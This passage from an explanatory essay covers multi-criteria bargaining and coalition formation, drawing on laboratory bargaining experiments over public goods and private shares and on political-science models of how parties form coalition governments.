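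Rădulescu and colleagues report that when agents apply non-linear utility functions to averages, there may be no equilibrium, even in a game as simple as this one. A mediator who privately recommends an action to each city each year can't always produce one. Coordinating the cities' choices year by year makes no difference in this game, because the averages depend only on how often each city backs air. A binding agreement would end the switching, but terms that were better for one city would be worse for the other, because their utilities always add up to 4.

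### Honest answers and stable trade-offs

Local stability search relies on agents to answer truthfully, but they can have a reason to lie. Suppose the three researchers are in their cycle, and researcher 1 falsely says that she prefers 3 to 2. Since 3 prefers 1, the search returns 1 and 3 as a stable pair. Researcher 1 now has a partner and a productivity score of 1, when an honest answer might have left her alone with 0. But the pair isn't really stable, because she still prefers 2, who is alone and would accept her, so she can later leave 3.

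Economists address this problem with mechanism design, which sets payments so that agents do best by telling the truth. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a public tender for road maintenance in which the government wants to limit both cost and traffic delays. The payments give contractors a reason to report their true costs whatever weight the government puts on delays, so the government can choose the weight after seeing the options. They also cite work by Grandoni and colleagues on agents that maximise one criterion as long as others reach set thresholds. Effective mechanisms exist for such agents too. But these methods generally require agents to state their preferences exactly, which agents can't do if they don't know their own trade-offs, whatever the payments. Rădulescu and colleagues think that stating preferences exactly may be very hard or impossible for agents with several objectives.

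Even an honest agent can mislead the manager if her answers vary. If the agent who preferred (6, 2) to (3, 4) had made a mistake, the manager would exclude all weights below 0.4, including her true one, and might misjudge many other coalitions. The risk is greatest for the most informative questions, whose answers the manager can't predict. These often compare two coalitions that are close in value and good at different things, and Shubatt and Yang's experiments suggest that people are least consistent in such comparisons. A more careful search could treat each answer as evidence about the weights instead of a strict limit on them, but it would need more questions.

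Agents may also change their trade-offs on purpose. In *A Multicriteria Approach for Distributed Planning and Conflict Resolution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Moraïtis and Tsoukiàs let agents negotiate over the criteria, the scales and the model that evaluates their plans. In their example, two agents have to empty a room. One wants to maximise profit and the other to save time, and each has a skill that the other lacks. If they can't agree on a plan, they can reconsider how they judge plans, which allows agreements that fixed weights would rule out. However, a coalition that is stable under the current weights may not be stable after further negotiation. Moraïtis and Tsoukiàs also assume that the agents are "sincerely cooperative" and will give up some of their private goals to reach the common one, which is a stronger assumption than that they answer honestly.

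## Evidence from bargaining experiments and coalition governments

An agent that doesn't know its partners' trade-offs may offer them too much or ask for more than they will accept. In a laboratory, researchers can remove this uncertainty by paying participants according to a formula they all know, so each knows what every outcome is worth to the others. Researchers can then compare the agreements people reach with the ones theory predicts. Nobody can set such a formula for political parties, so political scientists have to use the governments that parties form to infer what the parties want.

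### A public good or private shares

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2011), in *Pork Versus Public Goods*, asked groups of five students to divide a budget of 50 francs. A group could spend francs on a public good, which benefited all five members equally, or give them to individual members as private shares. ("Pork" is American slang for public money that benefits one politician's district.) The payoff of member $i$ was

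$$U_i = \alpha\,x_i + (1-\alpha)\,0.7\,y,$$

where $x_i$ is the fraction of the budget that goes to member $i$, $y$ is the fraction spent on the public good and $\alpha$ is the weight on private shares. A payoff of 1 was worth $50. The weight was the same for all five members, and the researchers varied it between sessions.

Every member submitted a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it. The proposal took effect if at least three members voted yes. Otherwise, the budget shrank by 20 per cent and the group started again. After each agreement, the computer shuffled the participants into new groups. The participants were 250 students at Ohio State University, most of whom played twelve rounds.

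| Weight on private shares | Predicted proposal | Public good, predicted | Public good, accepted proposals | Proposals of the predicted type, round 10 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Public good only | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| 0.45 | Public good, and a share for the proposer | 48% | 93% | 40% |
| 0.55 | Public good, and a share for the proposer | 58% | 89% | 57% |
| 0.65 | Public good, and a share for the proposer | 68% | 55% | 41% |
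| 0.75 | Private shares for three members | 0% | 18% | 73% |

When the weight is 0.30, members have nothing to disagree about, because a franc spent on the public good is worth 0.49 to each of them, while a franc that a member keeps is worth only 0.30 to him. When the weight is 0.75, a franc is worth 0.75 to the member who keeps it and 0.175 to each member if it is spent on the public good. The proposer should then give two other members just enough to win their votes and keep 68 per cent of the budget. The three who share the money form a minimal winning coalition, which would lose its majority if any member left.

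Between these extremes, theory predicts that the proposer will keep some francs and use the rest for the public good, which can win all the other votes at once. Suppose the weight is 0.55 and the proposer uses a fraction $y$ of the francs for the public good. A member who votes yes gets $0.315y$. A member who votes no has a one in five chance of making the next proposal and keeping the private share, so she can expect $0.8\,[0.315y + 0.11(1-y)]$. These payoffs are equal when $y$ is about 0.58, which would give the proposer $20.65 and everyone else $9.18.

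In this middle range, theory predicts that spending on the public good will rise as its value falls. A higher weight on private shares makes each franc of the public good worth less and the chance to propose worth more, so the proposer has to offer more of the public good to win votes. Participants instead spent less on the public good as the weight rose from 0.45 to 0.65. In two extra sessions, the researchers switched the weight between 0.45 and 0.55 partway through, and the same people again spent less on it at the higher weight.

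Other predictions were more accurate. Groups accepted the first proposal in 86 per cent of rounds, whereas the theory predicted they always would. In the middle range, only about 12 per cent of proposals in the first round had the predicted form, but this share grew with practice.

The main reason for the failure seems to be how people voted. Fréchette and colleagues estimated that, in all three middle conditions, a voter who stood to earn a given amount was more likely to vote no if the proposer stood to earn more. Proposers therefore could not get the unequal divisions that theory predicts passed. Given how people voted, a proposer would have maximised her expected earnings by spending 89 per cent of the budget on the public good at a weight of 0.45 and 84 per cent at 0.55. In the later rounds, proposals of the predicted type spent an average of 87 and 85 per cent on it.

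So voters seem to have had a criterion that the formula left out, but a general preference for equality or for the good of the group does not explain all the results. With a weight of 0.75, spending everything on the public good would have paid each member the same $8.75 and given the group more in total than any division into private shares. Such a proposal would almost certainly have passed, but only 6 per cent of proposals did this. Most proposers shared the money among three members. When these proposals passed, the proposer earned about $15, the two partners about $11 each, and the other two members almost nothing. The proposer's earnings also had no clear effect on votes in this condition.

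In *Greasing the Wheels* (2015), Christiansen used theory and another experiment to study whether people who dislike inequality spend more on a public good that everyone enjoys equally. He found that a dislike of inequality limits the proposer's power and generally makes payoffs within a coalition more equal. But it doesn't always increase spending on the public good, because it also changes which kinds of proposals pass.

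These experiments can show that changing the weights changes coalitions, because the researchers set the weights. But they can't show how people weigh criteria that have no common unit, because the public good and the private shares are both sources of money, which the payment formula combines into one number.

### Adding money to a dispute about policy

In a related experiment that Christiansen, Sotiris Georganas and Kagel published in 2014, groups of three bargained over a policy, represented by a point on a line, and a division of private payments. Each participant had a preferred policy and earned less the further the group's choice was from it. A proposal needed two votes to pass.

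Private payments can change who makes the best partner. In a made-up example, Ann, Ben and Cleo have $20 to divide. Ann's preferred policy is 0, and she loses $3 for each unit of distance from it. Ben prefers 4 and loses $2 per unit, and Cleo prefers 10 and loses 50 cents per unit. If they could bargain only over policy, Ben would be Ann's natural partner because his position is closer to hers.

| Ann's partner | Policy with the highest joint payoff | Partner's loss on policy | Joint payoff | Each one's half |
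|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 | $8 | $12 | $6.00 |
| Cleo | 0 | $5 | $15 | $7.50 |

With payments, Ann does better with Cleo, whose position is further away but who cares much less about policy. Cleo accepts a policy of 0 in return for $12.50, which leaves her with $7.50 after her loss from the policy. A model based only on the distance between positions would predict the wrong coalition.

The table is based on the assumption that partners choose the proposal with the highest joint payoff and share that payoff equally, a rule called the efficient equal split. According to Christiansen and Kagel, this rule fitted the 2014 results better than the equilibrium that game theory predicts. It again fitted better in their follow-up experiment, in which participants divided private costs instead of gains. In both experiments, groups passed proposals with significantly less delay than when they bargained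 over policy alone.

A second criterion therefore made agreement easier here, although it helped make every team unstable in the example of the three researchers. The results differ because these participants could pay each other. Cleo can accept money in return for a policy she dislikes, but the researchers had no way to compensate someone who cares about creativity for joining a less creative team.

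### Office, policy and votes

Parties in a coalition government also bargain over policy and over ministries, which they can divide among themselves. In *A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties*, Strom (1990) found three kinds of models in earlier research, each of which gave parties a single aim: to win as many votes as possible, to gain office (the jobs and other private benefits that come with power), or to influence public policy.

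Each single-goal model has trouble explaining some parties. In 1983, Britain's Labour Party ran on a platform that Strom calls "electorally suicidal", which is hard to explain if a party wants only votes. Small centrist parties in Italy often left governments mid-term even when they had no chance of joining another, which counts against the idea that they wanted only office. In Ireland, Fine Gael got very little of its policy from its coalitions with the Labour Party, so it probably wanted more than policy.

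Strom proposed that parties pursue a mixture of all three, and described a party's behaviour $B$ as

$$B = w_1V + w_2O + w_3P, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1,$$

where $V$, $O$ and $P$ stand for vote-seeking, office-seeking and policy-seeking behaviour. A party that pursued only one aim would have a weight of 1 on it, and he thought such parties unlikely to exist. The 1999 book *Policy, Office, or Votes?*, which he wrote with Wolfgang Müller and others, also holds that party leaders value all three, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Muller and Strom*.

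Party leaders value votes only as a means to office and influence. But parties that govern tend to lose votes afterwards, partly because voters can compare their promises with their record. Joining a government may therefore give a party office now but less of it later. Suppose joining is worth 3 units to a leader during this term and loses votes that would be worth 4 units after the next election. A leader who values future benefits as much as present ones will stay out, while one who values them less than three-quarters as much will join.

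Strom argued that party leaders whose members can easily remove them will care less about future elections, because they may no longer be in charge when the benefits arrive. This is surprising, since one might expect such leaders to work harder for votes.

A trade between office and policy can benefit both partners in a coalition. Suppose one party puts a weight of 0.7 on ministries and 0.3 on policy, and its partner has the opposite weights. If they split both equally, each gets 0.5 out of a possible 1. If the first takes all the ministries and the second decides all policy, each gets 0.7. This assumes that parties can bargain over the two separately. Most of the research that Strom reviewed also assumed this, although Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle had argued against it. If whoever runs the environment ministry also sets environmental policy, a party can't give up the ministry and keep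 its policy.

### Minimal winning and connected coalitions

Theories that assume parties have a single aim make sharper predictions about which parties will govern together. In 1962, William Riker argued that parties treat office as a prize to divide, so they have no reason to share it with a party whose seats they don't need and should form minimal winning coalitions. In 1970, Robert Axelrod added closeness in policy. He expected coalitions to be connected, meaning that no outside party lies between two members on the main policy dimension. He also expected them to include no party they could drop without losing their majority or leaving a gap.

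Suppose a parliament has 100 seats and four parties. From left to right, they are the Left with 30 seats, the Greens with 10, the Centre with 25 and the Right with 35. A majority needs 51.

| Coalition | Seats | Minimal winning? | Minimal among connected majorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, Centre | 55 | Yes | No |
| Centre, Right | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Left, Right | 65 | Yes | No |
| Left, Greens, Centre | 65 | No | Yes |

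Riker's theory allows the first three coalitions, and its strictest version selects the Left and the Centre because they have the smallest majority. Axelrod's theory excludes that pair because the Greens lie between them. It allows a coalition of all three, so the Greens can get into government because of their position, even though the Left and the Centre don't need their votes.

Axelrod's theory uses connection as a satisfaction condition, so it gives no reason to prefer a coalition of the Centre and the Right to the three-party coalition. It also ignores how far apart neighbouring parties are, even though the Centre might be almost identical to the Greens and strongly opposed to the Right.

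The experiment with 50 francs suggests when Riker's theory should work. Participants mostly formed coalitions of exactly three when private shares were worth the most to them, and spent nearly everything on the public good when it was worth the most. If parties care mainly about jobs, which only members of the government can hold, they have a reason to keep the coalition small. If they care about policy, it affects them whether or not they are in the government, and a party may be content to let others hold the ministries.

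That could help explain minority governments, in which the governing parties hold fewer than half the seats. They are common in many parliamentary democracies, although theories that assume parties seek only office predict that the other parties will use their majority to take over. Strom points out that some parties decline invitations to join a majority. In *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, Crombez (1994) offers an explanation based on the size and position of the largest party. When that party is small or far from the centre, his model predicts a surplus majority, a coalition with more parties than it needs for a majority. As the party becomes larger and more central, the model predicts a minimal winning coalition and then a minority government. His study of eleven democracies supported this pattern.

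One possible reason is that a large party in the middle is hard to outvote. The parties to its left and right would have to agree on a policy to replace its own, and most changes that please one side displease the other.

### Predicting which government forms

The theories predict sets of coalitions that might form. To find out how much each feature of a coalition matters, political scientists use a choice model. Each time a country needs a new government, they list every possible combination of parties and treat the government that forms as a choice from that list. If we count single-party and minority governments, four parties can form $2^4 - 1 = 15$ governments, and ten parties can form 1,023.

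The usual model is the conditional logit. It gives each possible government $j$ a list of features $x_j$, such as whether it is minimal winning and how far apart its members are in policy. The probability that it forms is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta \cdot x_k}},$$

where $\beta$ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the sum runs over all the possible governments. The researchers choose the weights that best fit the governments that actually formed. A positive weight on a feature means that governments with that feature form more often than otherwise similar ones.

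Lanny Martin and Randolph Stevenson used this approach in an influential 2001 article that tested size, ideology and institutions together. They restate some of the results in *The Conditional Impact of Incumbency on Government Formation* (2009). Other things being equal, a minimal winning coalition was about twice as likely to form as a surplus majority. The outgoing coalition was about six times as likely to form as any other, a larger effect than that of any measure of size or ideology. The outgoing coalition returned to office immediately about 35 per cent of the time.

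We can apply these ratios to the four parties. Eight of the fifteen possible governments have a majority, and three of those are minimal winning. If we consider only these eight and let only size matter, each minimal winning coalition has a probability of 2/11, about 18 per cent, and each of the others has half that. Suppose that the Left, the Greens and the Centre governed together before the election. The probability of their coalition rises from 9 to 38 per cent, while that of each minimal winning coalition falls to about 13 per cent. Their coalition is then the most likely government, although Riker's theory excludes it.

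Hanna Bäck and Patrick Dumont found a similar difference in 2007 with newer data. When their model used only the conventional measures, size and ideology, 12 per cent of its predictions were correct, which is far better than guessing among hundreds of possible governments. When the model also included which coalition had just been in office, this rose to 32 per cent. The better model was still wrong about two times in three, and most of its improvement came from a fact about the past that doesn't show what parties want.

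Martin and Stevenson therefore looked for reasons why outgoing coalitions have an advantage, some of which concern the parties' preferences. Parties that have governed together know each other's limits, such as which compromises a partner can get its own activists to accept. Staying together also saves them the time and effort of negotiating a new agreement. This second reason resembles Simon's satisficing, since a coalition that works well enough may last even if a better one is possible.

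Other explanations concern the rules. In some countries, the outgoing government has the right to make the first proposal or can stay in office after an election. It may also remain in power while negotiations continue, which helps it if they fail. The parties in such a government could return repeatedly without preferring each other to the alternatives.

To separate the effect of partners' preferences from that of rules, Martin and Stevenson examined how the previous government had ended. A public quarrel makes partners less willing to work together but doesn't change the constitution. The advantage disappeared if the partners had fallen into serious conflict or had lost seats, even after allowing for the effect of lost seats on the coalition's size. Preferences therefore matter, but rules do too, because those that favoured outgoing governments made it much easier for them to stay in certain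 circumstances.

Voting was also crucial in the laboratory, where a computer chose proposers at random. Proposers earned more than the others, but at weights from 0.45 to 0.75 their advantage was only about a fifth to a third of what theory predicted. The right to propose may be worth less than it seems if partners can refuse. The comparison with coalition governments is only suggestive, since students who meet for an hour have no shared history and no voters to answer to.

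These estimates also share a weakness of the conditional logit, which assumes that the ratio of two governments' probabilities doesn't depend on which other governments are possible (a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Suppose the Left, the Greens and the Centre governed together, but the Greens now refuse to join any coalition with the Left. The model divides the old coalition's 38 per cent among the remaining options in proportion to their probabilities, so a government with the Left and the Centre gains by the same factor as one with the Centre and the Right. But the Left and the Centre already have an agreement and only need to replace one small partner, so a government with both of them should gain more.

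*New Empirical Strategies for the Study of Parliamentary Government Formation* (2017) shows that the test researchers had used to check this assumption was biased against finding violations. It replaces the conditional logit with a mixed logit, in which the weights can vary from one occasion to another. This is more realistic if, for example, parties in one country care more about office than parties in another, a difference that a single average weight could hide.

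### Whether parties want office for its own sake

Even a perfect statistical model would not show what parties want, because the same behaviour can serve different aims. A party that demands the environment ministry may want the salaries and prestige, or it may want cleaner air. Strom defines office benefits as those beyond a post's value for winning votes and influencing policy, but an observer usually sees only that the party took the post. According to Janda's *Comparative Political Parties*, Ian Budge and Hans Keman concluded that parties seek office as a means of advancing policy. If they are right, what appears in a model as a strong desire for office may be a desire for policy.

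An observer could learn more from a party that has to choose between a third ministry and a law it has campaigned for. A single choice would show only which one the party preferred. To estimate how many ministries a law is worth, the observer would need to know about many such offers, including the ones parties refused, which they rarely publish.

Treating a party as one agent is also a problem. Strom thought that leaders who could do as they liked would mostly seek office, because it gives them private benefits. But they need activists to run their campaigns, and activists often work for little or no pay because they care about policy. Leaders can't always reward activists before winning power, and activists may doubt that leaders will keep their promises later. To reassure them, leaders may give activists a say in the party's policies or agree to promote candidates only from within the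 party. Both concessions make the party pursue policy more, even if nobody in it has changed their mind.

Newell objected to utility functions inferred after the event, and his objection also applies to weights inferred from a party's behaviour. Strom's account avoids it because an observer can check, before negotiations begin, how a party makes policy and recruits its leaders. Strom also predicted that if the state pays for parties' campaigns, they will rely less on activists and so pursue policy less intensely. Janda lists another of Strom's predictions, that parties will pursue votes more when elections are more uncertain. Evidence could show either prediction to be wrong, which makes them more useful than the claim that parties have three aims.

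His example of conflict inside a party is the British Labour Party. Especially from 1981, the party was sharply divided between winning votes and letting its members decide policy, and in 1983 it fought and lost an election on the platform he called suicidal. If the party is treated as a single agent, the platform suggests that it valued policy far above votes. But the platform could equally have been a bargain between leaders who wanted to win and activists who wanted the party to stand for something. A potential coalition partner would need to know which explanation is right, because an offer of ministries might satisfy the leaders and still fail when the activists have to approve it.
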